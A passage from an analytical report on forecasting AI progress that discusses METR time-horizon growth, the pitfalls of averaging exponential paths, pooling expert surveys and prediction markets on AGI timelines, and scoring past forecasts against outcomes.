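If the first doubling takes seven months from May 2026, the horizon becomes infinite in early 2038 with an r of 0.95, early 2032 with 0.9, and spring 2029 with 0.8. Telling these values apart would take many more measurements. METR similarly criticizes the AI Futures timelines model because its results are highly sensitive to exactly how growth accelerates, and there is little data on that.

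Revisions to such models show how much their forecasts depend on assumptions. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) estimates when AI will become a "superhuman coder", better at programming than the best human engineers. In April 2025, one forecaster's model, which extended the time-horizon trend, gave a median of 2027 and an 80% range of 2025 to 2039. After he updated it in May, the median was 2029 and the range was 2026 to 2052. The median from a second model, based on benchmarks and the remaining gaps between benchmarks and real work, moved from 2028 to 2030.

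A growth model also needs a link between its measure and the milestone. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes how the AI Futures Model links its measure to an automated coder, an AI that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using for coding. The model uses METR's time horizons to help estimate how much effective computing power such a system requires. The revised version adds evidence on revenue and on how much AI speeds up coding, so it depends less on a single benchmark, but the modellers still have to judge which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder.

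That judgement gets harder as horizons lengthen, because all of METR's tasks are self-contained, while most months-long human work involves collaboration. METR asks whether a model with a three-year horizon could replace someone on a three-year project, and concludes that there is no right answer, because none of its tasks involve repeated interaction with a person. A ministry of education can therefore use a horizon of several months as a rough indicator of difficulty, but not to identify which jobs AI can do.

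### Why the average path misleads

Once a planner has many simulated paths, the obvious summary is their average. For anything that grows exponentially, this is a poor choice.

Suppose there is an equal chance that a capability doubles every 4 months or every 12 months. The table shows how many times larger it becomes on each path.

| After | 4-month doubling | 12-month doubling | Average of the two | 8-month doubling |
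|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8 | 2 | 5 | 2.8 |
| 2 years | 64 | 4 | 34 | 8 |
| 3 years | 512 | 8 | 260 | 23 |
| 5 years | 32,768 | 32 | 16,400 | 181 |

After two years, the average growth is 34-fold, although actual growth is either 64-fold or 4-fold. The fast path contributes 94% of the average after two years and nearly all of it after five. A planner who used the two-year average would prepare for about half the growth of the fast path and ignore the slow path, which is just as likely.

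Averaging the doubling times first gives 8 months, or 8-fold growth in two years. Averaging the growth rates (three doublings a year and one a year) gives two doublings a year, or 16-fold growth in two years. So the same beliefs give two-year growth of 8, 16 or 34 times, depending on what the planner averages.

The median avoids this problem. A shorter doubling time always means a higher growth rate and a higher level later, so the planner gets the same path by taking the median of doubling times, of growth rates or of levels in each year. A full range of doubling times has a single median, but with only two equally likely paths the median could be anywhere between them, so the planner should show both.

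### A median path with bands

To illustrate, we started from METR's 3.1 hours in May 2026 and used three doubling times: a fast one of 7 months, close to the trend up to 2025; a middle one of 13 months, the superforecasters' average; and a slow one of 23 months, the experts' average. We treated the middle one as the median of a planner's uncertainty and the other two as the quartiles. That choice is our judgement; neither group stated it.

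| End of | Slower quartile | Median | Faster quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 3.9 hours | 4.7 hours | 6.7 hours |
| 2028 | 8 hours | 17 hours | 72 hours |
| 2030 | 17 hours | 61 hours | 780 hours |

By 2030 the middle half of the range runs from two working days to more than four months of work, with a quarter of the probability above that. If growth continued with a four-month doubling time, the horizon at the end of 2030 would be about 49,000 hours, or more than 20 years of one person's work. Anyone convinced that growth sped up in 2026 would have reason to shift the whole table upwards.

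A logarithmic scale is best for plotting such a path, because equal distances on it represent equal numbers of doublings. When Adamczewski plotted individual ESPAI forecasts, he showed the central 50% because he found that a 95% band would cover almost the entire plot. For planning, we would add the 10% and 90% levels in a lighter shade, because the damaging surprises lie outside the quartiles.

Bands describe each year separately, so a path can be inside the band in 2027 and outside it in 2029. Fewer than half of all simulated paths may stay between the quartiles throughout. If paths cross, for example because some start slowly and then accelerate, the median in each year may come from a different path, and the median line will look smoother than any real future. Plotting five or six complete simulated paths over the band makes both problems visible.

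### What a few questions cannot determine

All the paths in the illustration have a constant doubling time. The band therefore covers uncertainty about the pace but leaves out sudden changes in it, such as a chip shortage that halts progress for two years or a new method that brings several years' progress at once. The four Metaculus questions and two LEAP medians can't show such changes, because different paths can reach a milestone on the same date. For example, the horizon could reach eight hours by 2030 through steady growth, or it could stall until 2029 and then jump. A university choosing its courses in 2028 would face very different conditions in the two cases.

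The past record gives a very rough starting estimate of how likely the trend is to break. If we count 2019 through 2025 as six yearly intervals without a clear break, and assume beforehand that every yearly probability of a break was equally likely, the chance of at least one break in the next five years is 5/12, or about 42%. This calculation treats years as interchangeable, and the jump in 2026 may already have been a break. Still, 42% is high enough that a planner should include paths in which the doubling time suddenly halves or doubles, and check which decisions change.

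## Combining several surveys

A planner facing a wide range of possible paths can consult many more forecasts, going back more than fifty years. They narrow the range far less than a planner might expect from so many, but they show how much a predicted date depends on who answered and how the organisers worded the question. The calculations in this section are again our own unless we credit a source.

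### The surveys on record

The fullest list of these surveys is AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015). The original table has twelve rows, from 1972 to 2013, and the text adds the 2016 round of ESPAI. Four of the rows are groups that answered the same questionnaire, so the table covers nine separate surveys. By January 2024, when AI Impacts last updated the list, it had 20 surveys. Twelve of them yielded a median year for a 50% chance of human-level AI, ranging from 2035 to 2074.

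Many of the early surveys were small, and several organisers recruited at conferences on AGI. AI Impacts expects such respondents to lean towards early dates, because people who think a project will succeed are more likely to join it and people usually underestimate how long their own projects will take. But these respondents also know the most about the subject, so a planner can't simply discard their answers.

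The oldest survey is from 1972, when the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would show intelligence at adult human level. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reprints his results as percentages: 1% for ten years, 17% for 20 years, 19% for 50 years and 25% for longer. These add up to only 62, so they are more likely to be numbers of people. In that case the median is 50 years, or 2022, which AI Impacts also lists.

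In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom surveyed people from a conference on the philosophy of AI, people from two AGI conferences, members of the Greek association for AI, and the 100 most-cited AI authors. They received 170 answers to 549 invitations. The overall median for a 50% chance was 2040, although three of the four groups had medians of 2048 or 2050. The AGI conferences supplied 72 of the answers, with a median of 2040. The average of the four group medians is 2047.

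Two later surveys came shortly before the current wave of language models. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports 164 complete responses, collected at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) analyses forecasts that 296 machine-learning researchers made, mostly in late 2019.

Two surveys from 2026 are recent enough to use. One is LEAP, for which Murphy and colleagues recruited highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy experts. The other is a February poll of 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and existential risk.

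| Survey | Answered in | Respondents | What counts as arrival | Median year | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michie | 1972 | 67 computer scientists | Intelligence at adult human level | 2022 | History |
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | 170 people from four groups | Can do most professions at least as well as a typical human | 2040 | History |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | 2018 | 164 people at three conferences | One system can do 99% of paid human tasks at a typical human's level | 2074 | History |
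| Zhang and colleagues | Late 2019 | 296 conference authors | Machines together do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median paid worker | 2060 | History |
| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | 59 people | AI could do over 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply | 2033 | Current |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Expert panel | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 | Current |

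The four surveys marked as history all came before ChatGPT. They help show how opinion has changed, but they don't belong in an estimate made in 2026.

A compilation's figures are worth checking against the original papers. AI Impacts lists a median of 2040 for the 100 most-cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey, but the paper gives 2050 for that group and 2040 for all four groups combined. Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked about five levels of capability, and AI Impacts chose the most demanding one for its figure of 2074.

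### How much an average can improve

Averaging surveys, like averaging individual respondents, cancels only the errors they don't share. Suppose that n surveys each miss the true date by an error with variance σ², and that any two of these errors have a correlation of r. The variance of the average is

(1/n²)·[n·σ² + n·(n − 1)·r·σ²] = σ²·[r + (1 − r)/n]

Adding surveys shrinks the second term in the last bracket but doesn't change the first term, r. The table shows how much averaging reduces the standard error, which is the square root of this variance.

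| Correlation between errors | Four surveys | Twelve surveys | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 71% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 31% | 40% | 45% |
| 0.7 | 12% | 15% | 16% |

If the errors of twelve surveys have a correlation of 0.7, the surveys together give about as much information as 1.4 independent ones. For example, if every survey shares one error with a standard deviation of 10 years and also has its own error of about 6.5 years, the correlation is 0.7 and a single survey's total error is about 12 years. Averaging four surveys reduces the total error to 10.5 years and averaging twelve reduces it to 10.2, but no number of surveys can bring it below 10 because the shared error remains.

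The correlation of 0.7 is an illustration. Nobody can measure the correlation for AGI dates until AGI arrives, and even then there will be only one outcome to compare with the forecasts. But several things suggest that it is high.

### Why the errors are likely to be similar

The surveys recruit from the same places. Every round of ESPAI recruited authors from the conference ICML, as did Zhang and colleagues, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues found many of their respondents there. Where respondents are recruited makes a big difference to their forecasts. In a 2017 survey by Toby Walsh that AI Impacts also lists, the median dates were 2061 and 2065 for two groups of experts, but 2039 for people who had read an online article about a poker-playing AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that people at the conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates, with less uncertainty, than people at the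 two general conferences.

Organisers also reuse each other's questions. Müller and Bostrom worded theirs so that readers could compare the answers with earlier surveys, and Zhang and colleagues adopted ESPAI's two framings. Reuse makes comparison easier, but it also repeats any fault in the wording. The framing effect in ESPAI appeared again in Zhang and colleagues' survey, where people asked for a year predicted waits 57% shorter than people asked for a probability.

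Forecasters also read each other's forecasts. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and experts worked in teams and wrote down their reasons. Hadshar quotes one team that cited Metaculus, AI Impacts' survey (ESPAI) and the researcher Ajeya Cotra's timelines, and wrote that "it may be wise to defer somewhat" to people who had studied the question closely. Averaging the tournament with Metaculus and ESPAI therefore counts some opinions twice.

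The research group Convergence Analysis calls this pattern an information cascade. It suggests treating some new forecasts as repetitions of old ones, but concedes that telling which ones is extremely hard. AI Impacts' *A summary of AI surveys* describes the agreement between early surveys as "probably mostly evidence that people talk to each other". It adds that the agreement is still some evidence of accuracy, since wildly different answers would have proved that surveys are unreliable.

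Sarma and colleagues are more optimistic. They describe expert surveys, prediction markets and models of computing power as independent approaches, and argue that the recent shift towards earlier dates is more convincing because it appears in all of them. We think "independent" is too strong. The people behind all three saw the same AI models come out, and some of the forecasters were watching each other. The shift may well be a correct response to real progress, but it is closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

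LEAP's forecasts of METR's time horizon for the end of 2026 may also share an error. Experts, superforecasters and the public gave similar figures, so if the horizon turns out much longer, all three groups will have underestimated it by nearly the same amount.

### Repeated surveys and new ones

Correlated errors reduce the benefit of averaging surveys, but they help when comparing them. The variance of the difference between two surveys is 2σ²(1 − r), which shrinks as the correlation r rises. If a question makes everyone answer ten years too late in both 2022 and 2023, subtracting one date from the other removes that error. Repeating the same questionnaire is therefore a good way to measure change, even when both dates are badly wrong.

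Zhang and colleagues compared their results with the 2016 ESPAI in two ways. They first reanalysed the 2016 answers with their own pooling method, which gave a median of 2058, close to the 2060 from their new sample. They also resurveyed the 2016 respondents and matched 49 of them to their old answers. In that group, the median moved later, from 2062 to 2076, but the change was not statistically significant in so small a group. The respondents' forecasts for several narrower milestones had moved earlier.

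LEAP surveys a larger group repeatedly. In 2025 and again in 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7 and electricity is at level 8. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Because the same people answered both times, a different mix of respondents can't explain the rise.

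Comparing answers to different questionnaires doesn't show how researchers' views changed. Müller and Bostrom asked about most professions and a typical human, while AI Impacts asked about every task, and the two surveys sampled different sorts of people. The move from Müller and Bostrom's median of 2040 to the 2023 ESPAI's 2047 therefore doesn't mean that researchers lost confidence over those ten years.

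Different questionnaires can reveal how much the wording matters. Gruetzemacher and colleagues put all five of their definitions to the same people. The combined forecast gave even odds that AI systems could together do 50% of paid tasks within about 12 years, 90% within 25 years and 99% within 50 years. For one broadly capable system that could do 99%, it gave even odds within 56 years. The choice of definition moved the date from about 2030 to 2074 within a single survey.

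Between surveys, a similar difference in definition had almost no effect. Zhang and colleagues asked about more than 90% of tasks and got 2060, while respondents to the 2016 and 2022 rounds of ESPAI, who were asked about every task, gave 2061 and 2059. We suspect that people separate 90% from 99% when they see both on the questionnaire, and answer with a general idea of human-level AI when they see only one, though differences between the samples may explain part of the similarity. The similar dates are a reason not to adjust one survey's date with a ratio taken from another. Doubling the wait that Zhang and colleagues found, as the ratio between 90% and 99% would suggest, gives a date around 2100 for a definition their respondents were never asked about.

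A survey can also use a method so different that it raises doubts about the whole approach. The economist Robin Hanson informally asked about ten AI specialists how far their subfields had come towards human-level ability in the past 20 years. Most said 10% or less, which implies a wait of around 200 years if progress continues at the same pace. AI Impacts asked similar questions in 2016 and, on a first look at the data, did not find such long waits. Hanson's result may therefore reflect his small sample more than his method.

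### Five steps to a pooled probability

A planner who still wants one number from several sources can get it as follows:

1. **Align the definitions.** Write down what each source counts as arrival and leave out any source that forecasts something irrelevant to the decision. Adjust a date for a stricter or looser definition only if the same people answered both versions.
2. **Convert to common dates.** Turn waits into calendar years, counting from when people answered, and then read every probability curve at the same year. A 50-year wait from 2018 means 2068.
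3. **Make conditional answers unconditional.** Some forecasts assume that the milestone will arrive eventually, or that no disaster will stop research.
4. **Choose the weights.** Do this before seeing the result.
5. **Pool the probabilities.** Use one of the rules described earlier, and try a second one as a check.

LEAP needs the third step. Its organisers define AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. The definition allows the system to cost up to five times as much to run as the human labour. The organisers then asked how likely it is that more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists and, if so, in which year.

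The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance to the first question and 2050 as the median year for the second. Multiplying the two gives the ordinary probability:

P(by 2050) = P(before 2100) × P(by 2050, if before 2100) = 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

So the chance by 2050 is roughly 40%. The same multiplication gives a 20% chance by 2039 and a 60% chance by 2065, the conditional quartiles. If the probability rises linearly between 2050 and 2065, it reaches 50% around 2057 or 2058, which is the date to compare with medians from other sources.

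The result is approximate because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people. For example, three experts might give probabilities of 50%, 80% and 100% for AGI before 2100, and conditional probabilities of 20%, 50% and 90% for 2050. Multiplying the medians gives 40%. But if we multiply each expert's two answers and then take the median, the result can be anywhere from 25% to 50%, depending on which expert gave which answers. Having the individual responses would remove this uncertainty.

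AGI could also exist before most panelists agree that it does. They might take a year or two to agree, or might never agree about a system that meets the definition. The 40% is therefore probably a little low as a forecast of the technology itself. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal raises this type of problem about another LEAP question.

### A worked figure for 2050

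We can now combine LEAP with two other sources. The lognormal curve fitted earlier to Metaculus's February 2026 figures for the general AI question gives about 84% by 2050. The 2023 ESPAI curve for HLMI passes 50% in 2047 and 80% in 2110, so a straight line between those points gives about 51%. With equal weights, the mean is

(84% + 51% + 40%) / 3 ≈ 58%

The geometric mean of odds gives about 61%. The two rules nearly agree because none of the three probabilities is extreme.

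We left the ESPAI figure at 51%, although it is three years old, because the obvious updates would move it in opposite directions. The curve put roughly 7% of its probability on dates before October 2026, and HLMI had not arrived by then. Removing that part and rescaling the rest lowers the figure to about 47%. But researchers gave earlier dates in the 2024 round, and moving the whole curve five years earlier to match the new median raises the figure to about 54%.

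Other choices matter more, as the table shows. Each row changes one thing in the basic calculation.

| Version | Chance by 2050 |
|---|---|
| Basic calculation: three sources, equal weights, mean | 58% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 61% |
| ESPAI's HLMI figure averaged with its FAOL figure (about 20%) | 53% |
| LEAP's median of 2050 mistaken for an unconditional one | 62% |
| Metaculus figures from the second half of 2026 (about 90%) | 60% |
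| Half of the weight on Metaculus, a quarter on each survey | 65% |
| Metaculus left out | 46% |
| AI safety leaders added as a fourth source | 67% |

For the last row, we fitted a lognormal to the safety leaders' median answers of 2030 for a 25% chance and 2033 for a 50% chance, which gives about a 93% chance by 2050. Adding these 59 people moves the result by nine points, three times as much as changing the pooling rule. They know the subject well, but people who think AGI is far away have less reason to work on AI safety, so the group was likely to give early dates whatever the evidence. The planner's list of sources largely determines the answer, so the planner should settle the list in advance and publish it.

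### Should different definitions go into one average?

The 58% combines forecasts of three different events. Metaculus users are forecasting AI passing a set of tests that includes assembling a model car, ESPAI respondents are forecasting machines that can do every task, and LEAP panelists are forecasting a vote among themselves. No single outcome could settle the combined forecast, so nobody can score it.

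One defence of pooling is that the definitions matter less than who answers the surveys. LEAP's AGI should be easier to reach than HLMI in most respects, because it excludes physical work and allows a system to fail at a tenth of the tasks and cost more than a human. It is harder in others, since the system must beat very good professionals and be on sale. On balance, we would expect LEAP's milestone to have a higher probability by 2050, but its probability is eleven percentage points lower. Differences in respondents, survey dates and pooling methods must outweigh the difference in definition. Averaging ESPAI and LEAP therefore seems reasonable to us as a rough summary of expert opinion on human-level AI.

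Adding Metaculus is harder to defend. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave 2060 as the median year for a system to pass tests much like those in the general AI question, with an Atari game in place of the model car. In a follow-up survey, Hadshar reports, the median superforecaster gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, defined as cheap systems that can fully substitute for human labour, or AI that transforms the world as much as such systems would. More people answered the follow-up, but that can't explain such a large gap. These forecasters thought that passing the tests was very different from replacing workers.

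A planner who cares about jobs should therefore treat the Metaculus figure as something close to an upper limit. If passing the tests is easier than replacing workers, then replacing workers can't be the more probable of the two. For a planner who mainly wants to know when a single system will show very broad ability, the 84% is the most relevant of the three figures, though the surveys suggest it may be too high.

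### Equal weights, weights by record, or no weights

Equal weights are the usual choice when nobody knows which source is best. They are simple, and the planner can't adjust them to get a preferred answer. But they give too much weight to a group that is counted more than once. For example, adding the 2016, 2022 and 2023 rounds of ESPAI as separate sources gives AI Impacts three times the weight of a group with one survey. It's better to count each distinct group of forecasters once, using only its latest usable answer.

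Equal weights can also make the combined estimate less accurate if one source is much worse than another. Suppose one survey has a standard error of 10 years and another 15 years, with a correlation of 0.7 between their errors. Their simple average has a standard error of 11.6 years, so the planner would have done better to use the first survey alone. The best weight for the second survey is slightly below zero. If the errors were uncorrelated, it would be about 30%.

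This seems to favour weighting by past accuracy, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues included four questions about near-term milestones, such as self-driving cars, to assess how well their respondents could forecast. Four questions are far too few to rank anyone. A more serious problem is that groups with good records on short-term questions disagree about AGI. Metaculus users and LEAP's superforecasters both have such records, but the Metaculus forecasts imply an 84% chance of AGI by 2050, while the superforecasters' answers imply only about 44%. The second figure is derived from their 80% chance before 2100 and conditional median of 2047, assuming their uncertainty is spread like the experts'.

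Relying on forecasting records would also have been questionable in 2022. In the tournament, superforecasters gave a 21% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI existed, while the small group of experts gave 46%. By 2026, the superforecasters in LEAP were giving slightly earlier dates than the experts. The questions and participants differed, and nobody yet knows who was right. But a planner who ignored the experts in 2022 because the superforecasters had a better record would have followed a group whose counterparts in LEAP now largely agree with the experts.

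The third option is to report the sources side by side, as 80,000 Hours does with five groups of experts. This presents each number with its definition and shows the disagreement that an average hides. But readers then have to weight the sources themselves, and many will pick the date they like best.

We would report the separate figures first and add an equally weighted average only where a calculation needs a single number. Suppose a ministry is considering a training centre that must operate until 2050 to repay its cost, and would build it only if the chance of human-level AI by then is below 70%. The average of 58% is below that threshold, as are the ESPAI and LEAP figures, but the Metaculus figure of 84% is above it. The ministry should find out whether the centre's courses depend on tasks that a system able to pass Metaculus's tests could do. It could also rent a building for ten years,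 which would cost more per year but would let it postpone deciding which forecasters to believe.

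## Checking past forecasts against what happened

Past errors help a planner decide which forecasters to believe and how wide a range to put around their dates. But few AI forecasts have resolved, and the easiest way to score them makes forecasters seem to underestimate the speed of progress even when they don't. The calculations are our own unless we credit a source.

### How to score a forecast

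The Brier score measures how far probabilities were from what happened. The scorer writes 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't, then averages the squared gaps:

B = (1/n)·Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the probability a forecaster gave to event i, oᵢ is the outcome, and n is the number of events. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives four events probabilities of 90%, 60%, 30% and 10%, and only the first and third happen. The squared differences are 0.01, 0.36, 0.49 and 0.01, so the score is about 0.22. Forecasting 50% every time would have scored 0.25, and choosing probabilities at random would score 0.33 on average.

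Some events are easier to forecast than others, so a score is hard to interpret without a baseline. If one event in ten happens, a person who always says 10% scores 0.09 without knowing anything about the individual events.

For forecasts of dates and quantities, a planner can check coverage, the share of outcomes that fall between the forecaster's 25th and 75th percentiles. About half of the outcomes should fall in that range. If far fewer do, the forecaster's ranges are too narrow.

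A forecaster can have a decent Brier score and still lean towards early or late dates, so the direction of the errors needs a separate check. For yes-or-no events, the simplest check is to add up the probabilities and compare the total with the number of events that happened. In the example, the probabilities add up to 1.9 and two events happened, so the forecaster had no obvious lean.

### Milestones that haven't happened yet

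Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster thinks that each of ten milestones is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 20 years. After five years, two or three of them will probably have arrived, each at least five years before its median date. Anyone who scores only those will conclude that the forecast dates were much too late, because the score leaves out every milestone that will arrive after its median date.

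The solution is to score every milestone at the same cut-off date. For each milestone, the scorer uses the probability curve to find the forecast chance of arrival by that date, then records 1 if the milestone had arrived and 0 if it had not. The scorer then calculates the Brier score over the whole list. In the example, the forecaster gave each milestone a 25% chance of arriving within five years, so the expected number of arrivals was 2.5, close to the actual number.

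In an early study of 259 Metaculus questions on AI, looking only at the resolved questions gave a misleading picture of forecasters' timing. The study used the community prediction from a quarter of the way through each question's life, before the answer became obvious. Of the 41 questions that asked for a date, seven had resolved, six of them earlier than the median forecast and five before the lower quartile, which suggests that the forecast dates were too late. But forecasters had given 11 of the 41 questions at least a 25% chance of resolving by the time of the study. Their quartiles imply that at least 5.75 of those 11 should have resolved, and only four had. By that measure, the forecast dates were, if anything, too early.

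Even that conclusion depends on someone settling the questions promptly. According to comments on Metaculus, one of the unresolved questions should perhaps have counted as settled. The person who wrote many of the platform's AI questions told the study's author that he would resolve up to 40 overdue ones within weeks, but 18 months later he had not done so.

The study's other results came from questions that had all resolved. Among 16 questions about quantities, eight outcomes suggested faster or less safe progress than forecasters expected and eight suggested slower or safer progress, so the forecasts didn't lean in either direction. But coverage was very poor, with only two of the 16 outcomes falling in the middle half of the forecast distribution. If the ranges had been right and the questions independent, the chance of two or fewer would have been about 0.2%.

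On 41 yes-or-no questions about AI developments, the forecasts implied that about 17 or 18 would happen, and 11 did. The Brier score was 0.203, almost exactly what perfectly calibrated forecasters would expect from the same probabilities, so the score alone would not have shown that the forecasts leaned towards fast progress. The author put the chance of 11 or fewer at 2.5%, assuming the questions were independent, which AI questions rarely are. Half of the questions also lasted 77 days or less.

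In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander reports on a later comparison covering 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. The forecasts beat a simple formula based on how often similar events had happened before, by 1.25 points on all questions and by 0.88 points, about 30% less, on AI questions. He notes that Metaculus may simply ask harder questions about AI.

### Scoring the 2016 survey

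The 2016 round of ESPAI included 32 narrow milestones, and Levermore scored all of them in February 2023, six and a half years after the survey. Respondents had forecast when a leading laboratory could build each system within a year, so he allowed a year for building and used their forecasts for five and a half years. He judged that 10 milestones had been publicly achieved, with a 90% range of 7 to 15, and estimated that the experts had expected about nine. Their Brier score was 0.21.

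He also tested whether the experts' forecasts were generally too early or too late. Multiplying every predicted wait by 1.5 would have worsened the score to about 0.27, and dividing every wait by 1.5 would have worsened it to 0.29.

The method's weak point is how he estimated probabilities between the dates respondents gave. If they gave a 10% chance at three years and 50% at ten, he counted the forecast for five and a half years as 10%. He considered this unfair to the experts and thought fitting a full curve would be better.

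We repeated the calculation with straight lines between the points. The expected number of milestones comes to 9.2, which supports his rough estimate of nine, but the Brier score rises slightly, to 0.22. Interpolation improves some forecasts and worsens others. For example, it raises the forecast for beating the best players at the video game Angry Birds from 50% to 80%, although no system had done so.

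The experts' score of 0.22 is no better than the score from giving all 32 milestones the same 29% chance. The experts were right about roughly how many milestones would be reached, but their opinions about which ones did not improve the score. Those opinions did contain some information, since shuffling the interpolated forecasts at random among the milestones gives a worse average score of 0.27, but the experts were more confident than that information justified. Levermore found that AI had progressed faster than expected in writing and coding, and slower in games and robotics.

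Some of his verdicts are debatable. He first calculated a score of 0.19, then changed two verdicts after readers objected. He also counted AI as unable to write a high-scoring school history essay, but Alexander dated that milestone to 2023, the year by which the experts had given it even odds.

Alexander compared the year by which the experts gave each milestone even odds with the year it happened, and found six that they had placed too early and six too late. He took this as a sign of no consistent bias, but the even split is partly a result of when he checked. In his table, the experts had given 15 milestones even odds by 2026. Six of those had already happened, and they are the six placed too late. The other nine couldn't count as placed too early until 2026. Repeating the comparison at the end of 2026 will cover 28 of the 32 milestones.

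### The 2022 survey did much worse

AI Impacts asked about the same 32 milestones in the summer of 2022. Alexander graded those answers less than a year later and found that nine milestones had happened, all sooner than the experts had expected.

The fact that none of the nine milestones came late is uninformative, because the earliest even-odds date in the survey was 2024. But eight of the nine happened when the experts' answers gave them less than a 10% chance of happening by then. Even if all 32 milestones had a 10% chance, only about three should have happened, so the bias from unreached milestones can't explain this result.

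Part of the failure came from respondents not knowing what AI could already do. The 2022 respondents expected a machine to play poker well enough to beat top professionals in 2027, but a program called Pluribus had done so in 2019. Some may have assumed that a question about the future couldn't be about something already done. That wouldn't explain their forecasts for the five milestones that ChatGPT reached three months after the survey, which they had expected to take four to ten years. The order in which they expected milestones to be reached had a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 with what happened.

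Alexander's explanation is that people give a wait that sounds reasonable, regardless of the year they are asked. If a problem seems hard but solvable, they say six years in 2016 and six years again in 2022. If the problem is then solved in 2023, the 2016 forecast looks much better than the 2022 one, although both came from the same rule. The survey answers partly fit this explanation. Repeating the same waits would have moved every milestone's date six years later between the two surveys, and the median milestone's date moved three years later.

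Planners should therefore be wary of treating the 2016 result as proof of skill. The waits that people found reasonable in 2016 may have matched what happened over the next six years by luck.

### Forecasts for 2025

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, reviewed forecasts that 421 people made for the end of 2025. The AI Digest, a publication about AI, had recruited most of them through its newsletter and X posts. About three-quarters had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half of the 421 expected HLMI by 2030, much sooner than ESPAI respondents did.

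The table shows the median forecasts. The second column gives the score with o3, a new OpenAI model, where o3 had raised the top score during the survey.

| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine-learning problems (1 = human expert) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: repairing real software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
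| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. They were 20 points too low for Cybench and 12.6 points too low for OSWorld, but 7 points too high for SWE-bench Verified. Forecasters expected public concern to be about three times as high as it was.

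The largest error was in revenue, which was nearly twice the forecast. The starting figure was out of date, but Epoch AI calculates that this explains only part of the error. Even with the correct starting figure of about $6.4 billion, the 2- to 3-fold growth that many respondents assumed would have given at most $19.2 billion, whereas revenue actually grew about 4.8-fold.

Forecasters also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. All three ratings rose.

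The review also compared people who expected HLMI by 2030 with those who expected it later. The first group gave higher benchmark forecasts, but the two groups were about equally accurate overall, with the second slightly ahead by a margin that could easily be chance. A year of benchmark results therefore gave hardly any reason to prefer one group's HLMI dates to the other's.

### Forecasts for 2026

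LEAP's panelists underestimated progress by more. One question was about LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert expected the best system to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33% of one quarter's problems, about five years earlier than the median expert had forecast. The problem set changes over time, so scores on later sets may be lower, but the institute says the question can't now resolve below 33%. In earlier work, the institute found that subject experts and superforecasters had also underestimated progress on three other benchmarks.

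A wider review, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026), compares forecasts from the previous 18 months, including Todd's own as a LEAP panelist, with results. It gives an even higher figure for LiveCodeBench Pro, 53% by the end of 2025. Todd had forecast 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026, higher than most panelists did, but the top score reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue at the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Despite their good general record, superforecasters were less accurate than AI experts, according to Todd.

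The biggest surprise was in mathematics. The median respondent in the December 2024 round of ESPAI expected AI to solve a long-standing open problem in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed that one of its models had solved a Millennium Prize problem. Full validation could take years, so it is too early to score the forecast, but Todd points out that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

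Reviews like this one are also biased towards finding that forecasters underestimated progress, because a forecast for December 2026 can prove too low in July but can't prove too high until the year ends. LEAP's time-horizon forecasts, for instance, were nearly overtaken within weeks. This bias can't explain a score of 94% against a forecast of 32%, but it means that counting misses in October overstates how one-sided they are. Todd thinks his forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies may turn out too high.

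### Forecasts that ran too fast

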